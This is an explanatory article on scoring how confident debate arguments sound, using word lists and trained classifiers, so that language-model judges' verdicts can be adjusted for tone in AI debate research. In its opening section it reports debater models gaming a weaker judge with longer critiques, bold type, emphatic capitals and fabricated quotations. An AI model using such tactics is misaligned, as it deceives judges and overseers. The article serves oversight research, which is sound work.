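# Measuring expressed confidence and hedging in arguments to correct language-model judges

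## What expressed confidence is and why a debate judge's verdicts may need adjusting for it

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two language models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another language model, picks the winner. The judge knows less than either debater and has little to go on beyond their arguments, which differ in how sure they sound as well as in their facts and inferences. Expressed confidence is how sure a text sounds to a reader, regardless of what its author believes or whether it is right.

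A judge that favors the side that sounds more confident will sometimes reward tone over substance. One statistical remedy is to score how confident each argument sounds, estimate how much those scores affect the verdicts, and remove that effect.

### Debate and its judges

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. In their example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because one of the agents had a reason to bring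 them up. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

They also expected human judging time to run short, and suggested training models to predict the human verdict. Many later experiments use a language model as the judge. Experimenters then have to make sure the judge knows less than the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) let only the debaters see the whole story each question was about, and made them argue for the right answer exactly half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) relied on a gap in ability instead. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were non-experts or weaker models. Debate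 raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The model judges improved less reliably. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Debaters can mislead a judge by learning what persuades it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs the critiques kept getting longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit, with a penalty that grew with the excess, stopped this, but the critic then began to use bold type and emphatic language. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it bluffed with fabricated quotations and capitals for emphasis,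 and the judge was easily swayed. These are observations from transcripts, and the emphatic tone appeared together with the fabricated quotations, so they do not show how much effect the tone had by itself.

### Taking an influence out of a verdict

A covariate is a measured feature that an analyst includes in a statistical model to estimate its effect and remove it. Age is a covariate when comparing hospitals' survival rates, because a hospital that admits older patients will look worse than its rivals until the comparison adjusts for age. A verdict regression makes the same kind of adjustment for a debate judge. For each debate, the analyst records who won and the features of the two arguments (which one was correct, how long each was, how confident each sounded), then fits a weight to each feature. The weight on confidence estimates how much a more confident tone moves the judge when the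 other recorded features stay the same.

The weights act on log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If a judge picks side A in 60% of debates, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the log-odds are about 0.41. An even chance has log-odds of 0. Suppose a more confident tone adds 0.5 to side A's log-odds. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.47, and side A wins about 71% of the time. If side A was already winning 90% of the time, the same 0.5 raises its win rate only to about 94%. The same weight therefore changes the win rate much more in close debates than in lopsided ones, and no weight can raise a probability above 100%.

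Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, fitted a regression to human judges' verdicts on 68 debates, written by a language model, about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of the debates, one side got a rhetorical push: an anchoring first impression, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. Sometimes the push went to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect, which let the researchers separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth. The regression predicts the log-odds of choosing side A from one variable, which is +1 if side A had the push, −1 if side B had it and 0 if neither did. Across 369 participants, the push raised a side's chance of being chosen by 8.6 percentage points. That figure may overstate the average effect of such rhetoric, since the researchers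 kept only debates in which the push had already swayed at least one of six language models.

Liu and colleagues did not include a confident tone among their four pushes, but their design also applies to it. They knew which side had the push because they had added it themselves, but in an ordinary debate somebody has to measure how confident each side sounds.

### Sounding sure, being sure and having reason to be

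In an invented example, the debaters dispute whether last night's backup finished before the power cut. Only the debaters, not the judge, can read the server log, which records the end of a complete backup at 02:41 and the loss of power at 02:56.

> **Argument A.** I think the backup finished before the power cut. According to the log, it ended at about 02:40, perhaps fifteen minutes before the lights went out.

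> **Argument B.** The power cut undoubtedly interrupted the backup, and we know that the file was never completed. The other side's timeline is unclear and falls apart on inspection.

Argument A is right and argument B is wrong, but B sounds much surer. How sure an argument sounds is its expressed confidence, which a reader can judge from the wording without seeing the log. Warranted confidence is how sure someone who has read the log should be of the claim. Here it is close to certainty for A's claim and close to zero for B's. Held confidence is how likely the author thinks the claim is to be true. A reader can't infer it from these two texts, because the experimenter may have had the same model read the log and argue each side in turn.

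*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) names two of these senses. Internal certainty is the probability that a model assigns to its output, and external certainty is the confidence that an observer reads in the text, chiefly from what the paper calls its linguistic assertiveness. Even this paper mixes the senses, however. It introduces "epistemic calibration" as a match between a model's internal confidence and its language, but later defines it as a match between the model's language and its "actual reliability or correctness". A model that is sincerely sure of a falsehood and states it firmly is calibrated under the first definition but not under the second.

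Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish faithfulness from calibration. Wording is faithful when it reflects what the model would do if asked again, so "I am confident" should mean that it would probably repeat the answer. Calibration concerns whether confidence matches how often the answers are correct. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, if a debater hedged every claim to the same degree, the hedging wouldn't help a judge tell which claims were correct.

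Faithfulness can also be measured numerically. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds the gap between how decisive each sentence sounds and how confident the model is, then subtracts the average gap from 1. If both sentences of argument B sounded 0.9 sure and the model gave their claims a probability of 0.1, the score would be 0.2. Perfect agreement scores 1, and wording unrelated to the model's confidence scores about 0.5.

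Tone can be evidence. If speakers hedge mostly where their evidence is thin, it is sensible for a judge to discount hedged claims. Telling the judge to ignore tone, or adjusting its verdicts to remove the whole effect, would then throw information away. The problem is overweighting, which means giving expressed confidence more influence than its value as evidence warrants.

Expressed confidence probably has little value as evidence in debates. The experimenter often decides which side each debater defends, and the reward for winning is the same on either side. Models' own reports of confidence don't inspire much trust either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with the probability that the model had assigned to that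 answer. On classification tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The models gave numerical ratings rather than hedging within an argument, so the result applies to debate only indirectly.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a debater's beliefs do affect its arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had the models debate those questions. The models persuaded the judge more often when the side they defended matched their prior view, though the win rates alone cannot show whether confident wording was the reason. Oddly, when another model compared arguments in pairs, it preferred those that debaters had written against their own view, particularly for clarity and relevance.

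### The words that carry confidence

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how certain a claim is. A hedge is a marker that lowers expressed confidence, and a booster is one that raises it, but the terms took time to acquire these meanings. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, introduced "hedge" for words whose job is "to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in how well things fit categories. For example, a robin is a bird, but a penguin is "sort of" a bird. His list therefore includes "very" and "strictly speaking" as well as "sort of" and "more or less", and much of it has nothing to do with how sure the speaker is.

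The shift to the writer's commitment is clear in the linguist Ken Hyland's work on research articles. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005) offers a general model of how academic writers take positions and address their readers. *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge* (Hyland, 2008) describes a hedge as showing the degree of confidence that the writer thinks it *wise* to attribute to a claim, while boosters such as "definitely" express certainty. What is wise depends partly on tact, so a biologist with no private doubt may still write "we propose several possible reasons" to leave colleagues room to disagree. This is one more reason to distinguish the confidence writers express from the confidence they hold.

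The most useful scheme for work on language models comes from *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which draws on this literature to study how such markers in a prompt change a model's answers. It sorts markers into weakeners and strengtheners, and uses "booster" only for strengtheners that assert certainty outright. The backup dispute has an example of each kind.

| Kind of marker | Example | What it does |
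|---|---|---|
| Approximator | "about 02:40" | Blurs the content of the claim |
| Plausibility shield | "I think the backup finished" | Lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim |
| Booster, in the narrow sense | "undoubtedly interrupted" | Asserts certainty |
| Factive verb | "we know that the file was never completed" | Takes the truth of the claim for granted |
| Evidential | "the log says" | Names where the information came from |

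Approximators such as "about" may not belong among hedges, because someone can be quite certain that a backup ended at *about* 02:40. Zhou and colleagues left approximators out of their experiments because trivia questions have discrete answers, but a debate over times, doses or costs will contain many of them.

Factive verbs, such as "know", are more misleading. "We believe that the file was never completed" leaves open whether the belief is true, whereas "we know that the file was never completed" presupposes that it is. If the file was in fact completed, anyone with the log can see that the second sentence is wrong, since nobody can know a falsehood. The judge doesn't have the log, so it can't check the claim this way.

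Evidentials, phrases that indicate where a claim comes from, can support the claim ("According to Wikipedia") or distance the speaker from it ("I heard"). In argument A, "the log says" appears among several hedges but probably makes the argument more convincing, so a score that counted it as another hedge would be misleading.

### Why confidence is harder to control for than length

Programs that follow the same rule will get the same counts of words and bold passages. Arguments A and B are each 27 words long, and neither has any formatting within its sentences, so a verdict regression that adjusted only for length and formatting would not adjust for any difference between them. Experimenters can also control these features in the arguments themselves, by imposing a word limit or removing bold type.

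Banning every booster from a debate would not remove expressed confidence. A debater could still write "The power cut interrupted the backup", which contains no marker and sounds entirely certain. Plain assertion is already confident, so an absence of markers does not mean a neutral tone. Hyland adds that writers do not always put their stance into words. Experts may notice, for example, that an author has declined to draw an obvious conclusion. For that reason, Hyland confined his study to grammatical devices.

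Confidence has to be inferred from the text as a whole, and readers differ in their judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues had fourteen people rate the assertiveness of texts from a sample of 800. An individual rater's scores typically had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average rating, which is decent agreement but much lower than the agreement between two word counts. Any instrument, meaning any procedure that turns a text into a confidence score, has to estimate something readers only partly agree on, and it will add errors of its own.

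Many of those errors occur because the same word can be a hedge in one context but not in another. "It is unclear whether the backup finished" is a hedge. In argument B, "unclear" is an accusation about the opponent's timeline, and if anything it makes the speaker sound surer.

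## Counting hedges and boosters with word lists

The simplest way to measure expressed confidence is to list hedges and boosters and have a program count how often they occur in each argument. The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, divided by the length of the argument. Most of the effort goes into deciding which words belong on the list and which matches to discard.

### Choosing the words and their direction

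Analysts usually begin with published lists. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared clinical notes drafted by AI with the versions that clinicians signed. They merged two earlier hedge lists and removed the duplicates, leaving 536 terms. Three reviewers independently labeled each term as pointing toward certainty, pointing toward uncertainty or neutral, and the majority label was final. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.72. Of the 536 terms, 386 pointed toward uncertainty, 104 were neutral and 46 pointed toward certainty.

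A kappa of 0.72 is respectable, but it measures agreement about words on a list, and the same words can mean something different in context. Three reviewers who saw "unclear" by itself would surely agree that it signals uncertainty, but that label would be wrong for the accusation in argument B. The labels also don't distinguish degrees of certainty. Clinicians' most frequent change was replacing "likely" with "possibly", which they did 71 times. This change makes a note less certain, but if both words have the same label, as seems probable, the score stays the same.

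At the other extreme, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted only words that rarely produce false matches. They had language models judge everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit and measured how assertively the models explained their verdicts. Their list has 12 hedges ("seem", "appear", "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain") and seven boosters ("clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely"). They left out "would" and "should", which often express hypotheticals or obligations. They also left out "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" after reading 200 random occurrences and finding no true hedges. "Your reaction is reasonable", for example, is an assertion, and it would take a word like "seems" to soften it.

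Word lists can give odd results when they include words that may not be hedges. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), which studies peer reviews for AI conferences, counts "if", "idea", "weird" and "clearly" as hedges. In a review, "clearly" may often be part of a complaint such as "not clearly explained". Debaters usually write "clearly" to express confidence, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva count it as a booster.

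Genre is part of the problem with word lists. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of tutoring between teenagers, notes that hedges serve different purposes in different domains, and that methods built on formal writing may not work on conversation. The hedges in its title, for instance, are there for tact.

### Matching the words in an argument

Some hedge lists include "doubt", and a program that searches for that string will also find it inside "undoubtedly" and count argument B's strongest booster as a hedge. Matching on word boundaries prevents this, because an entry then counts only when it appears as a whole word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva make an exception for "seem" and "appear" by allowing any ending, which catches "seems" and "appeared" but also "appearance".

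Counting also needs a rule for negation, because "clearly" shouldn't count as a booster in "not clearly". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discard a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. This rule doesn't change the counts for arguments A and B, because their only negation is the "never" in B, and none of the three words after it is a listed marker.

However, the rule fails when the examples change slightly. In "The backup did not finish and certainly failed", the program doesn't count "certainly" as a booster because "not" comes three words before it, even though "not" negates only "finish". In "The backup could not have finished", the program counts "could" as a hedge because the negation comes after it, even though the sentence is a flat denial.

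Some words are hedges only in certain grammatical contexts. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, merged several hedge lists for informal text and used a parser, a program that identifies each word's grammatical role. They count "pretty" as a hedge in "pretty certain" but not in "pretty cat", and "impression" only when it is the speaker's own. For "about" they borrowed a rule from Islam, Xiao and Mercer (2020), in *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text*. Such a rule counts "about" as a hedge in "about 02:40", from argument A, but not in a phrase like "a dispute about the backup".

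"Unclear" would need its own rule, which might count "it is unclear whether" as a hedge but ignore the word when it describes something the opponent said. The analyst has to foresee each such case and write a rule for it.

### From matches to a score

The last step is to divide by length. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use this formula:

> score = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / words

Argument A contains one listed word, the hedge "perhaps". Splitting the text at spaces gives 26 words (27 if the program also splits 02:40 at the colon), so the score is 100 × (0 − 1) / 26, or about −3.8. Argument B contains the booster "undoubtedly", but the program also wrongly counts "unclear" as a hedge. The two cancel out, giving a score of 0, the same as for a text with no markers. Without the false match, the score would be 100 × 1 / 27, or about 3.7. The false match therefore halves the measured gap between the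 two arguments, from about 7.5 to 3.8.

Even argument A gets its score partly by luck, because "perhaps" qualifies the fifteen minutes, not the disputed claim that the backup finished first. "I think" does hedge that claim, but it isn't on the list.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, use almost the same formula with a longer list that includes phrases such as "without a doubt" and "I guess". They simulated 7,500 discussions in which language models proposed and revised short labels for online comments. All the models' scores rose from round to round, and DeepSeek's were the lowest. The researchers had left DeepSeek's reasoning in its output, which they suspect lowered its score. Before scoring a debate, an analyst should delete any reasoning that the judge never sees.

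| List | Entries | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 12 hedges, 7 boosters | Word boundaries, three-word negation window, score per 100 words |
| Parfenova and colleagues | 70 hedging expressions, 65 certainty expressions | Difference between the counts, divided by length |
| Zhou, Guo and colleagues | 386 terms toward uncertainty, 104 neutral, 46 toward certainty | Phrase matching that ignores capitals, direction scores for each edit |
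| Quensel and colleagues | Hedges only, merged from several lists | Syntax rules, both raw counts and shares of all tokens |

A longer list misses fewer markers but produces more false matches. In the clinical notes, eight of the ten most frequent swaps between listed terms involved "or" or "if". An argument that sets out alternatives or conditions will use these words often, however confident it sounds.

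### Hedge counts and the strength of arguments

Quensel and colleagues used their counts to predict how well arguments did with human readers in two collections, IBM ArgQ and Cornell CMV. IBM ArgQ has about 5,300 arguments of at most 36 words on 11 debating topics. For each argument, 15 to 17 people said whether they would recommend using it unchanged in a speech, and the quality score is the share who said yes. Cornell CMV comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Each pair in the collection has two replies to the same post, one that the poster credited with changing their mind and one that they didn't.

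In ArgQ, each additional hedge was associated with a quality score 0.011 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and hedge counts explained only 0.27% of the variance in quality. On ChangeMyView, by contrast, each additional hedge was associated with 3.0% higher odds of persuading the poster, which would raise an even chance to about 50.7%. The pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of explained variance for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.0106, which is small but larger than the value for storytelling or any of the emotions in the study.

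The researchers conclude that hedging helps in personal persuasion and hurts where readers expect objectivity. The first half of that conclusion doesn't hold when hedges are measured relative to length. When they replaced the hedge count with hedges as a share of all tokens, the odds multiplier for ChangeMyView fell from 1.030 to 0.124, so hedging was now associated with failure to persuade. The 0.124 figure is for a change from no hedges to nothing but hedges, and one more hedge per 100 tokens would multiply the odds by about 0.98. The pseudo-R² also fell about thirtyfold, to 0.00035. The most likely explanation is that longer comments contain more hedges and also persuade more often, which would make the raw count partly a measure of length.

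In ArgQ, where every argument is short, hedges were associated with lower quality whether they appeared in the opening sentence or later. The drop was larger for hedges in the opening sentence, at 0.029 per hedge, a difference that can't be seen in a single score for the whole text.

Even the fullest regression models, which added storytelling, emotions and their interactions, explained only 3.96% of the variance in ArgQ and reached a pseudo-R² of 1.36% on ChangeMyView. These results are also only associations, because the writers chose how much to hedge. A careful writer may both hedge more and argue better, and the regressions can't separate the effect of hedging from the effect of care.

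### Human and language-model persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi et al., 2025) applied word lists to persuasion about questions with known answers. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while chatting with a persuader, who was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

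To look for reasons, the researchers counted hedges, boosters and maximizers per 100 words. They took the hedges from Hyland's work and the other two lists from a study of American English. "Booster" has a different meaning here, covering words for a high degree, such as "very" and "deeply". Maximizers mark the top of a scale, such as "completely" and "totally". Both lists therefore measure intensity, and certainty only indirectly.

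The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than human persuaders did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10.4 percentage points more compliance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 1.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 2.77), or about a fifth of Claude's 7.6-point advantage. Human persuaders used hedges roughly 40% more often than the models did, but neither hedges nor boosters predicted compliance.

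In a second study, which used DeepSeek v3, maximizers were again associated with compliance, and this time boosters were too. DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. The researchers reused the human persuaders from the first study, so the comparison between DeepSeek and humans is weaker.

It is hard to learn much from the booster results because the word list was poor. Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that "so", "right", "too", "much" and "well" are common words with many other uses. In one of their sample chats, Claude places New Zealand "down and to the right" of Australia, and a simple match would count "right" as a booster. "Definitely" is on none of the three printed lists, although it recurs in Claude's sample messages and the paper's discussion gives it as an example of a maximizer.

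The maximizer result is more promising, but nobody varied maximizers at random, and the researchers caution that these words may be proxies for other features of the models' writing.

### Where counting goes wrong

Modal verbs cause more errors on some topics than on others. "May" can express permission or possibility, and "must", which Parfenova and colleagues count as a sign of certainty, can express a duty or a conclusion. Quensel and colleagues count "should" as a hedge, but in one ArgQ argument about flu vaccination, the writer uses it to insist, "I should have a right to decide". Such sentences are common in policy debates but will be rare in a dispute over whether a backup finished.

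Quotation is a particular problem in debates because each side answers the other. If argument B added, "The other side says only that it 'perhaps' finished in time", the program would count A's hedge as B's, even though B is mocking it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because they were rare in their texts. In a debate, an analyst should remove them, but paraphrased hedges will still be counted. Hyland's list even contains "claims", which a debater is likely to use when describing the opponent's argument.

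A conditional sentence can express an inference with complete certainty, as in "If the log shows a complete backup at 02:41, the power cut came too late", but a word list that contains "if" will count it as a hedge. Arguments about plans, laws or hypothetical cases will contain more conditionals than arguments about a single event.

Hedges can also apply to side points. For example, a debater might write that the backup finished at 02:41 and that the lights may have flickered earlier. A reader would hardly take "may" as doubt about the backup. Longer arguments have more room for side points and quotations, so a smaller share of their hedges probably bears on the disputed claim.

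Longer texts accumulate more false matches. Dividing by length keeps these from steadily raising or lowering the score, but it makes the scores of short arguments noisy. One false hedge lowers the score of a 27-word argument by 3.7 and that of a 300-word argument by 0.33.

Plain assertion contains no hedges or boosters, so it scores 0, the same as a text with equal numbers of both. It is more common in some subjects than others. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in research from many fields. Hedges were almost universal in most fields but less common in two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because formal mathematics doesn't need them. Comparing the two sides of the same debate removes much of this difference, since both write about the same subject.

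A count can't separate kinds of hesitancy either. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes markers that tie a claim to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which sounds uncertain without saying what is uncertain. In 225 argumentative texts, performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the language models' writing as in people's. A simple total gives the two kinds equal weight, though readers may respond to them differently.

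When a word list's errors vary with the content of a text, they can create false correlations. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) examines four public commentators, among them the investor Ray Dalio. Keyword counts suggested that Dalio sounded more certain in months when he was more negative (correlation 0.851). When a language model classified sentences by their meaning, the correlation was 0.206 and no longer statistically significant. For two of the other commentators, negative language went with hedging instead.

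Dalio's figure is based on only 21 months, and the language model's labels may also contain errors. Still, the difference is large, and the paper attributes it to negation, words with several meanings and misread modifiers. In a debate, the side that criticises more could get a misleading score in the same way, and adjusting verdicts with that score would not remove all of the confidence bias.

### When to use a list

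A word list is still the best choice when other people need to see exactly why an argument got its score, because anyone can rerun the count and inspect every match. Counting also takes little computation, so an analyst can score all of a large collection, such as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's roughly 15 million words of explanations.

A word list's score also doesn't depend directly on whether the claim is true, an advantage that is harder to get from a more sophisticated instrument. Replacing "finished" with "failed" in argument A's claim that the backup finished before the power cut would leave its score at −3.8. A rater who knew the log's contents might find the false version less convincing and rate it as less confident. Truth can still affect the score indirectly, for example if debaters on the wrong side spend more time attacking their opponents and so use words like "unclear" more often.

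Word lists work best in experiments where the researchers added or removed the markers, because they know which words to count. They also suit collections of texts of similar length and genre. For debates in which models write freely, the analyst should first read a couple of hundred matches in context, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for their doubtful words, to see how many are false. If many are, the analyst needs a scoring method that takes whole sentences into account.

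## Training a classifier to score certainty

If a word list isn't enough, an analyst can have people rate how sure each text in a collection sounds, then train a model to predict their ratings. The model can use whole sentences, including wording that nobody would have put on a list. People often call this model a classifier, even when it outputs a number rather than a category.

### From ratings to a score

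Several people rate how certain each text sounds, and the classifier is trained to predict their average rating. The raters' instructions matter because the classifier will reproduce whatever influenced the ratings. If raters gave higher ratings to claims they believed, the classifier's score would partly measure plausibility, and adjusting for it would remove some of a judge's legitimate response to good arguments.

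The analyst then picks a base model already trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tunes it by continuing its training on the rated texts. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the ratings, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. For numerical ratings, the usual loss is the mean squared error. Suppose the average ratings out of 10 are 4 for argument A and 9 for argument B, and the model predicts 5 and 7. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the mean squared error is 2.5.

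The last step is to test the scorer on rated texts left out of training. If the analyst holds out texts at random, the test measures accuracy on the kinds of writing used in training. Holding out a whole source, such as every Reddit comment, shows how well the scorer handles unfamiliar writing. This second test is more relevant to debates, since few analysts will have enough rated debates to train on.

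### Tagging hedges

Early trained detectors looked for hedges but did not rate confidence. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built programs to find uncertain sentences in biology papers and Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the words or phrases that express uncertainty, called cues, and a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one.

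The organisers ranked programs by F-score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were uncertain with the share of uncertain sentences the program flagged. The best scores were 86.4 out of 100 for biology and 60.2 for Wikipedia. When programs had to identify the exact cue, the best scores were 81.3 and 36.5.

The gap is partly due to what the annotators marked. In Wikipedia, they looked for "weasel words", which make a statement vague or leave it without a source, as in "some people claim". Typical weasel words also include "clearly" and "obviously", which are boosters in a debate. A detector trained on these labels could mistake a debater's confidence for uncertainty.

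For the biology papers, some teams also tried to mark each hedge's scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. Knowing the scope would help when a hedge applies only to a side point, such as whether the lights flickered before the power cut. The best F-score was only 57.3, although an answer counted as correct only if the cue and both ends of the scope matched exactly.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would give a sentence with "probably" the same label as one with "just possibly".

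### Rating scientific findings

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Pei and Jurgens replaced the yes-or-no label with a rating from one to six. Trained annotators rated how certain scientific findings sounded in news stories and paper abstracts. Most findings sound certain, so Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many with hedges. The annotators' agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. After texts that weren't findings were removed, 1,551 findings had a certainty rating.

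The number of hedges had a correlation of only 0.55 with the ratings, partly because a sentence can express doubt without using a listed hedge. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no hedge from the list.

The best base model was SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. Averaged over five training runs, its predictions correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.63 on held-out findings and 0.57 on findings sampled at random. A simpler model that gave each word a fixed weight reached 0.55 and 0.44. Taking context into account helped, but SciBERT's predictions still left much of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

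The annotators also labeled which aspects of a finding were uncertain. Doubt about whether something was probable lowered the overall rating sharply, while vagueness about a number lowered it only slightly. This supports the suspicion that "about 02:40" barely makes argument A sound less sure. The annotators judged fewer than 10% of stated conditions to be uncertain, which is a reason not to treat every "if" as a hedge.

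Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, used one of Pei and Jurgens's scorers outside science. They had GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models write an explanation for each of two possible answers to a question about cause and effect. A linear model then picked the better explanation using features such as its coherence, its number of inference steps and how certain it sounded. The linear model closely resembles a verdict regression, except that it predicts the correct answer instead of a judge's choice.

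The certainty feature alone picked the correct answer 56% to 70% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Tone may carry some information even when the same model argues for both sides. But nobody had asked these models to persuade a judge. The researchers also summed the scores of all the assumptions in an explanation, so the total depended partly on the number of assumptions.

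### Five kinds of text

Ghafouri and colleagues wanted a scorer that would work in more domains, since Pei and Jurgens's model accepts only short texts and had learned only from science and news. Their 800 texts came in equal numbers from five sources:

- persuasive arguments by people and language models, collected by Anthropic
- comments on articles in the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper
- posts from ChangeMyView that had changed someone's mind
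- arguments by Llama 3 8B about whether political statements were true
- Pei and Jurgens's scientific findings

The coders rated each text from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 10, for language that leaves no room for doubt. Individual coders' ratings correlated with the average rating at 0.50 to 0.81, typically about 0.7.

The researchers compared Pei and Jurgens's original model, a version they fine-tuned on the new ratings, a model that used individual epistemic markers, and several versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. On texts held out at random, a fine-tuned GPT-4o did best, with less than half the error of the earlier methods. The researchers then trained on four sources at a time and tested on the fifth. The table gives the mean squared error on each held-out source, with averages calculated from those figures. Pei and Jurgens's original model and the prompted GPT-4o were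 not trained on the new ratings.

| Model | Persuasive arguments | Scientific findings | Llama arguments | News comments | ChangeMyView | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens, original | 1.91 | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.71 |
| Pei and Jurgens, fine-tuned | 2.60 | 2.08 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 2.35 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 1.85 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 1.53 | 2.15 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
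| Llama 11B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded ratings | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.08 |

The original Pei model does well on scientific findings but badly on persuasive text, the kind closest to debate. Its score of 0.83 on the findings may overstate how well it does, because Pei and Jurgens had trained it on findings from the same collection. Further training on other sources didn't fix its weakness on persuasive text, and nearly doubled its error on ChangeMyView.

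The 11B Llama is the only model with an error below 1 on every source. Anyone can also download its weights, unlike GPT-4o's, and rerun the scores later. GPT-4o prompted with only the coders' instructions had the lowest error of any model on ChangeMyView. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on rounded ratings lowered its average error only from 1.26 to 1.08, so an analyst should check whether prompting a strong model is good enough before paying for hundreds of ratings.

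### What an error near 1 means

These errors are on standardised scores, which have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a scorer that gave every text the average rating would have an error of 1. Most of the models in the table have a larger error than that, and the best model's error is only 13% smaller.

That is too harsh, because squared error also penalises mistakes that don't matter in a debate. If the predictions and the ratings both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the error depends only on the correlation r between them:

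> mean squared error = 2 × (1 − r)

An error of 0.87 then means a correlation of about 0.57. A human coder with a correlation of 0.7 would have an error of 0.6, so the best scorer would be somewhat worse than a typical coder. An error of 2 would mean no correlation, and the maximum error, 4, would mean the scorer ranked the texts exactly backwards.

The fine-tuned Pei model's error of 4.26 is above that maximum, so its predictions can't have had an average of 0 and a variance of 1 within each held-out source. Some of the error must come from predictions that were too high or too low overall, or too spread out. A scorer that rated every Reddit comment two points too high would have a large error even if it ranked the comments perfectly. In a debate, a constant offset like this cancels out when the analyst subtracts one side's score from the other's.

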